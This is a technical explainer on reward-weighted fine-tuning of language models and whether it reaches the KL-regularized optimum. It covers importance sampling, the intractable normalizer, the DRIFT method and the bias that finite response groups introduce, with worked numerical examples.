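# When reward-weighted fine-tuning reaches the KL-regularized optimum

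## The target policy, the weighted loss and the constant nobody can compute

Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains a language model on responses that the model itself has written. A scoring rule gives each response a number, its reward, and the model learns to imitate all the responses, each weighted in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Developers use the method in post-training, when they adjust a model that can already produce fluent text. Reinforcement learning is a better-established alternative, but it usually takes more compute because the model keeps generating new responses while it trains. Weighted fine-tuning can use a fixed file of scored responses and ordinary software for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text.

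Reward-weighted fine-tuning is appealing because, with the right weights and unlimited samples, it has the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. But the right weights include a constant that nobody can compute for a real language model, and whatever a developer uses instead may shift the optimum. Researchers disagree about how large the shift is and whether it does any harm.

### The objective and its optimum

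In reinforcement learning, a model is called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before alignment training. The reward r(x,y) may come from a second model that imitates human judgments, or from an automatic checker that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0.

Maximizing reward alone turns out badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under that rule puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on a handful of tied ones. The model loses its variety, and this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π_ref:

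J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_{y∼π} is the average over responses from π. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E_{y∼P}[ log P(y) − log Q(y) ]

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a smaller β allows a larger move. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most implementations of that method still use a KL penalty.

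The best policy under J has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Both terms average over the same responses, so they merge:

J(π) = −β E_{y∼π}[ log π(y|x) − log( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

The product inside the last logarithm would itself be a policy if it summed to one over all responses. It generally doesn't. Its sum is the normalizer,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

which is the same thing as the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses. Dividing by it gives a proper policy,

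π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and substituting that back into J leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so J is highest when π equals π*, the KL-regularized optimum. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states the last identity as a theorem. It implies that J for any policy π is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*) below its maximum.

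Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This separates two steps that are easy to confuse, choosing a target distribution and approximating it, and a training run can fail at either.

### A prompt with a 5% chance of success

In this example, the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. Thousands of differently worded responses may be correct, but they all have the same reward, so π* keeps them in the same proportions as π_ref. Only the split between correct and wrong changes, so a table needs just two rows to describe it.

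| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Raw weight exp(r/β) | Product | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | e^5 ≈ 148.4 | 7.42 | 0.887 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.113 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z ≈ 8.37 | 1 |

So the optimum answers correctly with probability about 0.887. For 0-or-1 rewards in general, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, give the optimum's success probability as pa / [1 + p(a − 1)], where p is the reference success rate and a = e^(1/β). This probability is sensitive to β. For the same prompt, it is only 0.125 at β = 1 and above 0.999 at β = 0.1, the value Mu and colleagues chose for their own experiments.

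π* has a reward of 0.887 and a penalty of 0.462, which leaves 0.425. A policy that always answers correctly has a reward of 1 but a penalty of at least 0.599, which leaves at most 0.401. Under this objective, overshooting and undershooting 0.887 are therefore both errors. Later sections measure each training procedure by how close it comes to 0.887.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. The terms *forward* and *reverse* describe that order when one distribution is a fixed target, π*, and the other is the model in training, π_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains. Forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), averages over responses from the target, while reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), averages over the model's own responses.

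Forward and reverse KL can be very different for the same policy. A policy that always answers correctly can have a reverse KL to π* as low as log(1/0.887), about 0.12, because it never produces the wrong answers on which the two policies differ most. Its forward KL is infinite, because it gives zero probability to wrong answers, which the target produces with probability 0.113. Forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it is high when the model leaves out something the target contains, and reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it is high when the model produces something the target makes unlikely.

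By the identity above, maximizing J means minimizing reverse KL to π*. (The penalty inside J is also a reverse KL, but to π_ref.) Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL, because it averages over a fixed set of examples and raises their probability. Both directions are minimized by π* if the model can represent it. If it can't, the best forward and reverse fits can differ.

### Importance sampling, with and without the constant

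Supervised fine-tuning on responses from π* would therefore work, but developers don't have those responses. They have only π_ref and a way to score its responses.

Statisticians met this problem long ago. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, P, from samples of another, Q, by multiplying each sampled value by the ratio of the two probabilities:

E_{y∼P}[ f(y) ] = E_{y∼Q}[ w(y) f(y) ], with w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

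A response that P produces ten times as often as Q counts ten times. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) dates the first use of importance sampling to 1950, when physicists wanted to estimate the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield, an event too rare for plain simulation to be practical. The method can recover every kind of average under P only if Q gives some probability to everything P can produce. In theory, π_ref always meets this condition because π* is π_ref rescaled by positive factors, but a small sample can still miss a rare response.

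With π* as P and π_ref as Q, the ratio is exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The reference probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the reward and the normalizer. In the running example, a correct answer should get a weight of 148.4/8.37, or about 17.7, and a wrong one about 0.12. If the responses were sampled from a different policy μ, the weight needs an extra factor of π_ref/μ.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every response the model could give. For responses of 100 tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum has about 10^470 terms, each of which needs a reward. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls computing Z(x) the key challenge in approximating π*. With 0-or-1 rewards, Z(x) equals 1 + p(a − 1), so the only unknown is p, how often the model already succeeds. The running example avoids the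 sum only by assuming that p is 5%.

Self-normalized importance sampling gets around the missing constant. It divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights:

E_{y∼P}[ f(y) ] ≈ Σ_i w_i f(y_i) / Σ_j w_j

Any constant that multiplies every weight now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. So w_i can be the raw exp(r/β), and Z(x) isn't needed. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) notes that in many applications this self-normalized form is the only kind of importance sampling available.

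The ordinary estimator is unbiased at any sample size, but cancelling the constant through self-normalization generally introduces a bias, which typically becomes negligible as the sample grows (Owen, 2025, *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*). The bias can be significant in some applications (*BR-SNIS*, 2022). With a sample of one, for example, the response's weight is divided by itself, so the information in the reward cancels along with the constant. The estimated success rate of π* is then 1 for a correct draw and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over many such draws, the estimate is 0.05, while the true rate is 0.887.

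### The loss and the training loop

Forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = E_{y∼π*}[ log π*(y|x) ] − E_{y∼π*}[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

Training cannot change the first part, which doesn't contain θ. Importance sampling turns the second into an average over reference responses, and a further average over prompts gives the weighted log-likelihood loss:

L(θ) = −E_x E_{y∼π_ref}[ (exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)) log π_θ(y|x) ]

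Du and colleagues derive it this way, and Mu and colleagues arrive at the same expression for conversations of several turns. In practice a group of N responses to each prompt stands in for the inner average, and the sum of the group's weights stands in for the normalizer:

1. Draw N responses y_1, …, y_N from π_ref for each prompt.
2. Score each one to get r_1, …, r_N.
3. Give response i its self-normalized weight, w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).
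4. Adjust θ to lower −Σ_i w_i log π_θ(y_i|x), summed over prompts, for as many passes through the stored data as seem useful.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so step 4 is standard fine-tuning with each token's loss multiplied by the weight of its response. Shu and colleagues, like Mu and colleagues, divide each raw weight by the group's average instead of the group's sum. If N is the same for every prompt, this makes all the weights N times larger, which a smaller learning rate can offset.

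If the group size is 8 and one answer is correct, that answer has weight 148.4/155.4, or 0.955, and the seven wrong answers share the remaining 0.045. If none is correct, which happens about 66% of the time at a 5% success rate, each answer has weight 1/8 and the model is trained equally on eight wrong answers. The group's average raw weight, which is the implied estimate of the normalizer, is 1 with no correct answer, 19.4 with one and 37.9 with two. The true value is 8.37, and no group of eight gives an estimate close to it. Only the average over a great many groups does, but step 3 divides within each group, before any such averaging.

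Researchers have drawn four different conclusions from this. Mu and colleagues treat the weighted loss as an exact reformulation of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and the group average as an estimate of Z(x) that improves with more samples. Others hold that a finite group changes the target itself. They draw on results like those of Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), whose *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* studies the soft best-of-N policy. This policy draws N reference responses and picks one according to its self-normalized weight, and in general it reaches π* only as N goes to infinity. A third view is that the changed target can be better to train toward. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies a loss that replaces the logarithm of the normalizer with the mean reward,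 and finds that this restrains training in a way the exact update does not. A fourth group avoids estimating the normalizer. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, fits the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref by regression, using the stale copy of the model that wrote the responses as π_ref, so that the unknown constant becomes an intercept the regression can eliminate.

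## The case that weighted fine-tuning is KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Mu and colleagues accept the derivation as it stands. By the identity for J, maximizing J minimizes the reverse KL to π*, while minimizing the exactly weighted loss minimizes the forward KL. If the model can represent π*, reinforcement learning and weighted fine-tuning therefore have the same solution, and a developer can choose whichever takes less compute. Weighted fine-tuning takes less because π* is fixed while the model changes, so the developer can use one file of stored responses for the whole run.

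Few researchers dispute the algebra. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) both give the same identity for J and credit it to Korbak and colleagues. Du and colleagues base their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting, on the same equivalence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also links the two kinds of training through π*, but cautions that popular reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize objectives that only approximate J. So a weighted fine-tuning run could, in principle, end up closer to π* than the reinforcement learning it replaces.

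### When the model cannot represent the optimum

Mu and colleagues prove that the direction of the divergence hardly matters close to the target, even if the model can't reach π* exactly. Each divergence shrinks with the square of the distance between the policies, while the difference between the two divergences shrinks with the cube. For the prompt from the running example, where π* succeeds with probability 0.887, a model that succeeds 85% of the time has a divergence of about 0.006 in either direction. At 50%, the reverse KL is 0.46 and the forward KL is 0.34. The guarantee is narrow, though, because their proof takes a neighborhood smaller than half the probability of π*'s rarest response, which is close to zero for long text.

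Further away, the two directions can lead to very different models. Suppose a model has to greet someone in two words and picks each word without knowing the other. "Good morning" and "Guten Morgen" both have reward 1, and mixtures such as "Good Morgen" have reward 0. The reference policy picks English with probability 0.6 for each word, and β is 0.2.

| Greeting | π_ref | π* | Best forward-KL fit | Best reverse-KL fit |
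|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.360 | 0.688 | 0.478 | 0.991 |
| German | 0.160 | 0.306 | 0.095 | below 0.001 |
| Mixed | 0.480 | 0.006 | 0.427 | 0.009 |
| Objective J | 0.520 | 0.870 | 0.566 | 0.798 |

Weighted fine-tuning with exact weights and unlimited samples would reach the forward fit. That policy uses the right share of English for each word, 69%, but it still mixes languages 43% of the time because it can't coordinate the two words. Its J is barely above the reference policy's. Reinforcement learning would reach the reverse fit, which almost always produces a proper greeting but has nearly stopped using German.

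*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact rule for the extreme case where the target is a mixture of non-overlapping parts and the model can reproduce only one of them. The reverse KL is then −log of that part's share of the mixture, so it is lowest when the model reproduces the largest part. The loss has no separate penalty for omitting the others.

Which failure is worse depends on what the model is for. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to reverse KL and calls forward KL the ideal but intractable solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse of a limited model to reverse KL. But if the goal is to maximize J, the reverse fit is the better one, because J measures exactly that divergence. Language models choose each word based on all the earlier ones, so they don't have this toy model's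 limitation. Their shortfall is probably much smaller, but it is hard to measure.

### From robot arms to language models

The method is older than language models. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted robots to learn to control their movements without trying random and possibly damaging ones. They generalized Dayan and Hinton's proposal to treat reinforcement learning as expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating an unknown distribution and fitting a model to it. This turned learning from immediate rewards into a regression that gives more weight to better-rewarded actions.

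Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) made the exponential target explicit in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*. Their first step divides each action's estimated future reward by a temperature, which corresponds to β, and multiplies the current policy by the exponential of the result. The second step fits a neural network to this target by weighted maximum likelihood. They found it hard to choose the temperature directly because rewards and KL divergences have no common scale, so they set a limit on the KL divergence between the target and the current policy and solved for the temperature that reaches it.

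Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive a target of the same form and project it onto the network by minimizing forward KL. They also cap their weights, which use the advantage, the amount by which an action's return exceeds the expected return in that state. Subtracting the expected return multiplies all of a state's weights by the same constant, which cannot change π*, yet they found the subtraction crucial in their experiments. This is likely because their loss leaves out Z, so the constant determines how much each state counts when one network is trained on all states.

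### DRIFT

Mu and colleagues apply the idea where the argument for saving computation is strongest, in conversations where a model gets several attempts at a problem. After a wrong answer, the user says it is incorrect and asks the model to think again. The conversation stops at the first correct answer or after five attempts. Their method, DRIFT (Decoupled Rollouts and Importance-Weighted Fine-Tuning), generates these conversations once, whereas online reinforcement learning would have to generate whole conversations at every update. The theory still applies if we treat the whole conversation as one response.

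DRIFT samples 16 conversations per problem from the reference policy. A success on attempt L earns 0.9^(L−1), and a failure earns nothing. From this the method subtracts 0.5 × (1 − E/L), where E is the number of distinct answers, to discourage repetition. At β = 0.1, the raw weights differ enormously:

- A correct first answer has a return of 1 and a weight of about 22,000.
- A correct second answer has a return of 0.9 and a weight of about 8,100.
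- Five different wrong answers have a return of 0 and a weight of 1.
- The same wrong answer five times has a return of −0.4 and a weight of about 0.02.

In a group with both successes and failures, then, DRIFT comes close to imitating the successes alone, with a preference for quick ones.

DRIFT also departs from its theorem. An exact implementation would apply a conversation's weight to every answer in it, including the wrong answers that preceded a success. DRIFT trains only on the final answer, with the earlier conversation as context, which Mu and colleagues call an approximation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they found the approximation more accurate than the exact version that the theorem covers.

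They trained three small open models on mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 128 examples per step, and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks and three of general knowledge and science. The scores are the average percentage of problems solved within five attempts.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4 | 48.1 | 64.8 |
| Single-turn supervised fine-tuning | 51.7 | 49.9 | – |
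| Single-turn PPO | 51.2 | 51.6 | – |
| Five-turn fine-tuning, equal weights | 54.9 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| STaR (imitates successful second attempts) | 55.1 | 52.5 | – |
| SCoRe (two-turn online RL) | 57.4 | 52.9 | – |
| UFO (five-turn online RL) | 60.2 | 56.1 | 67.9 |
| DRIFT | 60.5 | 55.6 | 68.3 |

The weights clearly help. The equal-weight baseline uses the same conversations and also trains only on final answers, and DRIFT beats it by 5.6 points on both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and by 2.7 points on Qwen2.5 7B. But that baseline also imitates failures. STaR, which discards failures, allows only two turns. Without a five-turn baseline that keeps only successes, it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from exponential weighting and how much from ignoring wrong answers.

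DRIFT and UFO, the strongest online method, differ by half a point or less in either direction. On the Llama model, DRIFT is ahead in mathematics (41.2 to 39.9) and behind on the general benchmarks (70.1 to 72.3), where Mu and colleagues observed UFO answering multiple-choice questions by elimination. DRIFT uses much less GPU time, which grows only slightly as the number of turns increases, while UFO's grows steeply.

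This is good evidence that weighted fine-tuning can compete with online reinforcement learning on a verifiable task, but weaker evidence that the two reach the same policy. Accuracy does not measure distance from π*, and two quite different policies can solve the same share of problems. One of the paper's experiments also suggests that reinforcement learning could still improve a model trained with DRIFT. When Mu and colleagues trained the 3B model with 100 steps of DRIFT followed by 100 of UFO, the average rose to 62.5, two points higher than with 200 steps of DRIFT alone.

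### Every positive weight has an implicit reward

Nothing in the argument depends on the exponential. Let g be any positive function of the reward with a finite average G(x) over reference responses, and consider the loss

L_g(θ) = −E_{y∼π_ref}[ g(r(x,y)) log π_θ(y|x) ].

Define the policy π_g(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) g(r(x,y)) / G(x). Substituting it into the loss gives

L_g(θ) = G(x) [ KL(π_g ‖ π_θ) + H(π_g) ],

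where H(π_g), the entropy of π_g, does not depend on θ. So the loss is lowest at π_θ = π_g. And because g(r) is the same as exp(β log g(r) / β), π_g is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward β log g(r). That is the implicit reward of the weighting, up to a constant for each prompt. The same proof works if g depends on the response in some other way.

Fine-tuning with any positive weighting is KL-regularized reinforcement learning for some reward, which makes the equivalence look less special. The important question is whether that reward is the one the developer intended.

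*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward itself as the weight, so the implicit reward is β log r. A response with reward 1 counts twice as much as one with reward 0.5, whereas with exponential weights at β = 0.2 it would count about 12 times as much. Linear weights also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 9 to every reward makes them nearly equal but leaves π* unchanged.

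Mukherjee and colleagues justify these weights differently, without a KL penalty. For any positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to u = π_θ/π_0, where π_0 is the policy that produced the data, gives

E_{y∼π_θ}[ r ] ≥ E_{y∼π_0}[ r log π_θ(y|x) ] + constant.

The right-hand side is the linear-weighted objective, so raising it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward only when π_θ equals π_0, and they expect it to be loose in practice. If two answers are equally likely under π_0 and have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy that maximizes the bound picks the better answer two-thirds of the time. This raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.83, but always picking the better answer would give 1.

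They tested the method on three-step question answering with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using grades from GPT-4o as rewards. On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy with written reasoning rose from 38% to 79%, compared with 70% for fine-tuning on only the best-graded conversations. On CoSQL, a set of database queries, accuracy rose from 20% to 65%, but the average grade, which the method was optimizing, fell from 5.65 to 4.91 out of 10. The exact target of linear weighting cannot have a lower expected reward than π_0, so training probably did not reach that target.

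A second version of their method subtracts the average reward for each prompt and divides by the standard deviation. This makes some weights negative, so the general fact no longer applies. The loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probability of a below-average response goes to zero. The result therefore depends on when training stops, which in their case was after one pass through the data. This version still had the best accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, so a method can evidently work well without a target policy.

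Many developers keep the successes and discard the failures. This gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, a limiting case in which the implicit reward of a failure is minus infinity. The target is then the reference policy conditioned on success. In the running example, this policy always answers correctly, so it puts more probability on correct answers than π* does. Giving failures a weight of e^−5, or about 0.0067, would make π* the target for β = 0.2.

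*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* treats this filtered policy as the natural target when rewards are 0 or 1. KL-penalized reinforcement learning can't use it directly as a target, because any policy that sometimes fails has an infinite reverse KL to it. The forward KL stays finite, so weighted fine-tuning can train toward the filtered policy directly, while the standard RL objective reaches it only in the limit as β goes to zero.

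### A tighter bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, but they want the model to move beyond the filtered policy. Fine-tuning on successes maximizes a lower bound on expected reward, and that bound gets looser as the model moves away from π_ref. To tighten it, they additionally weight each success by q/π_ref, where q is a distribution they can choose. The bound becomes exact as q approaches the model being trained. In practice, q is a slightly outdated copy of the model, and they clip or smooth the weights because the ratios can otherwise become very large.

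Their example is a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. The reference policy picks each equally often. Filtering for successes leaves twice as many right pulls as left ones, so the fine-tuned model picks the right lever two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. With the additional weights, training continues until the model always picks the right lever. That policy maximizes expected reward, but it overshoots the optimum for J at β = 0.2, which picks the right lever 92% of the time.

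Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. It scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 64.1%, compared with 60.6%. Another model had written the examples, and its probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the Qwen model from before fine-tuning in place of π_ref.

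Tightening the bound can make the model worse when nothing keeps it close to its starting point. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related method that weights each example by the current model's probability of producing it. The method's bound is provably tighter than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the model concentrates on fewer and fewer examples and drifts. After training this way on 10,000 medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. With a small KL penalty toward the original model, it rose to 42.0%. These methods may be good ways to raise reward, but optimizing a bound on expected reward does not lead to π*.

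### What the equivalence needs

The equivalence assumes that the responses are sampled from π_ref. If a different policy μ generated them and the weights don't correct for this, the target becomes proportional to μ exp(r/β). That is the KL-regularized optimum for the reward r + β log(μ/π_ref), which adds a bonus for responses that are more likely under μ than under π_ref.

It also needs a reward that is fixed once the response is known. Exponential weighting averages exp(r/β), whereas J depends on the average of r. For the left lever, which pays 1 half the time, the implicit reward at β = 0.2 is 0.86, not 0.5. Weighted fine-tuning would therefore pick the right lever 67% of the time instead of 92%, even with unlimited data. This problem arises when a grader gives the same answer different scores on different days, but not when an automatic checker always returns the same verdict. DRIFT assumes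 a consistent checker and fixed feedback, and Mu and colleagues leave noisier settings to future work.

Weighted fine-tuning can only upweight good responses that are already in the data. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, 16 samples contain no success 44% of the time. Online reinforcement learning keeps sampling as the policy improves, so it has more chances to find one.

The model must be able to represent π*, and training must reach the minimum. These two requirements conflict when the dataset is finite, because a sufficiently flexible model that fully minimized the loss on the stored responses would put all its probability on them. The theorem concerns the loss averaged over everything π_ref could have written. Developers stop training early and hope that the model has generalized from the sample, but the equivalence doesn't determine what policy they have at that point.

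The remaining condition, on the normalizer Z(x), is partly weaker than it looks. Dividing a prompt's weights by any fixed positive number, whether or not it equals Z(x), only multiplies that prompt's loss by a constant. With β at 0.2, leaving out Z(x) would make a prompt with a 50% success rate count about nine times as much as one with a 5% rate, but a model that can fit both would still reach π* on each. DRIFT's denominator, however, is an average over the same 16 conversations whose weights it divides, so it rises sharply whenever one of them succeeds. The proof does not cover a denominator that varies in this way for any finite group.

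## The case that a finite group trains toward a different policy

The denominator rises with the number of successes in a group, so it is larger, on average, for good responses than for bad ones, which shifts the optimum. For any finite group size, the soft best-of-N policy π_N minimizes the loss, and this policy generally differs from π*.

### What the group loss converges to

Suppose a developer draws a fresh group of N responses from π_ref for each update and weights them against each other. If w_i is the self-normalized weight of response i, the expected loss for prompt x is

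L_N(θ) = −E_{y_1,…,y_N∼π_ref}[ Σ_i w_i log π_θ(y_i|x) ].

The weights in a group are positive and sum to one, so we can read them as probabilities. The inner sum is then the average of log π_θ over a single response, picked from the group with those probabilities. Drawing a group and picking from it in this way is soft best-of-N sampling. Averaging over groups therefore gives

L_N(θ) = −E_{y∼π_N}[ log π_θ(y|x) ] = KL(π_N ‖ π_θ) + H(π_N).

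Only the KL term depends on θ, so a model that can represent π_N converges to it after enough training on fresh groups. The argument holds for any group size and any reward.

The group loss is an average of ratios, which generally differs from the ratio of averages that the exact loss uses. More training steps give a more precise average of the ratios, but neither more steps nor more prompts turn it into the ratio of averages. Eight groups of eight responses train toward π_8, while one group of 64 trains toward π_64, even though the total number of responses is the same.

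Even if a stored file has only one group per prompt, a model that generalizes across similar prompts averages over their groups, so π_N is again the natural target.

### The formula for π_N and its limits

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues introduced soft best-of-N as a way to choose among responses without training the model. In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), they derive its distribution from a symmetry: each of the N positions in the group is equally likely to supply the chosen response. This gives

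π_N(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · E[ N exp(r(x,y)/β) / ( exp(r(x,y)/β) + Σ_{j=2}^{N} exp(r(x,y_j)/β) ) ],

where the expectation is over the other N − 1 responses. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, write the same policy as π_ref exp(r/β) divided by a normalizer. It looks just like the formula for π*, except that this normalizer depends on the response y. A response with a high reward inflates its own denominator.

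If N is 1, the fraction inside the expectation is 1 and π_N equals π_ref. For larger groups, the fraction is at most N, so π_N cannot make any response more than N times as likely as π_ref does. In the running example, π* makes each correct answer 17.7 times as likely, which is out of reach for groups of 8 or 16 however long training runs.

A smaller β doesn't remove this limit. As β goes to zero, soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N, which always picks the response with the highest reward among the N samples. *BOND* (2024) trains a model toward that policy on purpose, and its formula for a continuous reference distribution contains the same factor of N. A very large β makes all the weights nearly equal, so the resulting policy is close to π_ref.

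### The running example with a finite group

For the prompt with a 5% success rate and β = 0.2, we can compute π_N exactly. If K of the N answers are correct, their combined weight is 148.4K / (148.4K + N − K). K has a binomial distribution, and averaging this weight over K gives the success rate of π_N.

| Group size N | Groups with no correct answer | Success rate of π_N | Shortfall from π* | Objective J |
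|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.050 | 0.837 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.182 | 0.705 | 0.159 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.323 | 0.564 | 0.248 |
| 16 | 44% | 0.518 | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| 32 | 19% | 0.714 | 0.173 | 0.403 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.830 | 0.056 | 0.422 |
| 128 | 0.1% | 0.868 | 0.019 | 0.425 |
| 256 | below 0.001% | 0.879 | 0.008 | 0.425 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.887 | 0 | 0.425 |

At N = 8, almost all of the shortfall comes from groups without a correct answer, which account for 98% of the wrong answers that π_8 produces. With exact weights, every wrong answer would have a weight of 0.12. In a group of eight wrong answers, the self-normalized weights (multiplied by eight to put them on the same scale) are all 1, so each wrong answer gets about eight times the weight it should.

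If the developer discards every group of eight that has no correct answer, the target's success rate rises to 0.959, above the optimum of 0.887. Those groups contain information about how rare success is, but the group loss gives that information too much influence.

The difference is larger with the settings Mu and colleagues chose for DRIFT, 16 samples and β = 0.1. If rewards were 0 or 1, π* would solve this prompt more than 99.9% of the time and π_16 would solve it 56% of the time, because 44% of the groups contain no success. Their actual rewards and their training on final answers complicate the comparison, but neither adds a success to a group that has none.

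π_8 is the optimal policy for a larger β than the one the developer chose. On this prompt, that β is 0.45, more than twice the developer's value. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, it is 0.23. A small group therefore acts like a stronger KL penalty, and the extra strength is greater on the hard prompt, so no single correction to β would work for both.

### Why averaging does not remove the bias

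Self-normalized importance sampling is a standard tool, and statisticians usually worry little about its bias. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) explains that, for large samples, the squared bias shrinks like 1/N² while the variance shrinks like 1/N, so most of the error in a single estimate is random noise.

Over a long training run, the bias matters more than the variance. At N = 64 in the running example, one group's estimate of the success rate of π* has a standard deviation of 0.179 and a bias of −0.056, so the bias makes up only 9% of the mean squared error. If a developer averages over 10,000 such groups, the standard deviation falls to about 0.002, but the bias is still −0.056. A long training run also averages over many groups, which removes most of the variance that textbooks emphasize and leaves the bias they can usually neglect.

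*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026) makes a related distinction between the weighted sample from one group and the distribution of one response picked from such a group, averaged over all possible groups. If the target is continuous, the weighted sample is as far from it as two distributions can be, because the sample consists of a few isolated points. The averaged distribution can still be close to the target. The group loss trains toward the averaged distribution, so its distance from π* is the one to measure.

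*BR-SNIS* reduces the bias without larger groups. It uses the same samples and weights, but repeatedly resamples from a pool that includes the previously selected sample. *Markovian Score Climbing* (2020) addresses the bias in variational inference, which fits a manageable distribution to one that can't be computed. It minimizes the same forward KL as weighted fine-tuning, but carries a sample over from each training step to the next through a random update that preserves the target distribution. This method provably converges to a local optimum of that KL. The ordinary group loss has no such guarantee because it starts afresh with every group.

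### The size and direction of the bias

Let w(y) = π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the exact importance weight, and let f be any bounded property of a response, such as whether it is correct. For large N, the leading term of the bias is

E_{π_N}[f] − E_{π*}[f] ≈ −(1/N) E_{π_ref}[ w² (f − E_{π*}[f]) ].

The error of one group's estimate is a fraction, with the group's average of w(f − E_{π*}[f]) as the numerator and its average of w as the denominator. Over many groups, the numerator averages zero and the denominator averages one. But both come from the same responses, so they tend to rise and fall together. Large denominators then tend to shrink positive errors and small ones tend to magnify negative errors, which pulls the average error below zero. *Uniform Race* (2026) derives the leading term of the average error from this dependence and shows that the remainder shrinks at least as fast as N^(−3/2)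 for bounded weights, even if some weights are close to zero.

The same expression is −1/N times the covariance of w and f under π*. For the success rate in the running example, it is −1.77/N. At N = 256 this gives a shortfall of 0.007, close to the exact 0.008. At N = 8 it gives 0.22, far below the exact 0.564, so the leading term is a poor approximation at the group sizes developers often use.

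The expected reward of π_N is lower than that of π* at every finite N, unless all responses have the same reward. The ratio π_N/π* is the average of N / (w(y) + Σ_{j=2}^{N} w(y_j)), which falls as w(y) rises, so π_N shifts probability from responses with higher rewards to responses with lower ones. Other properties can shift in either direction. For example, if longer responses from π* tend to have higher rewards, π_N will usually produce shorter responses than π*.

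A general guarantee comes from Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*. Their bound uses ρ = E_{π_ref}[w²], which is 1 when π* equals π_ref and grows as the two move apart. For any property f with values between −1 and 1,

|E_{π_N}[f] − E_{π*}[f]| ≤ 12ρ/N.

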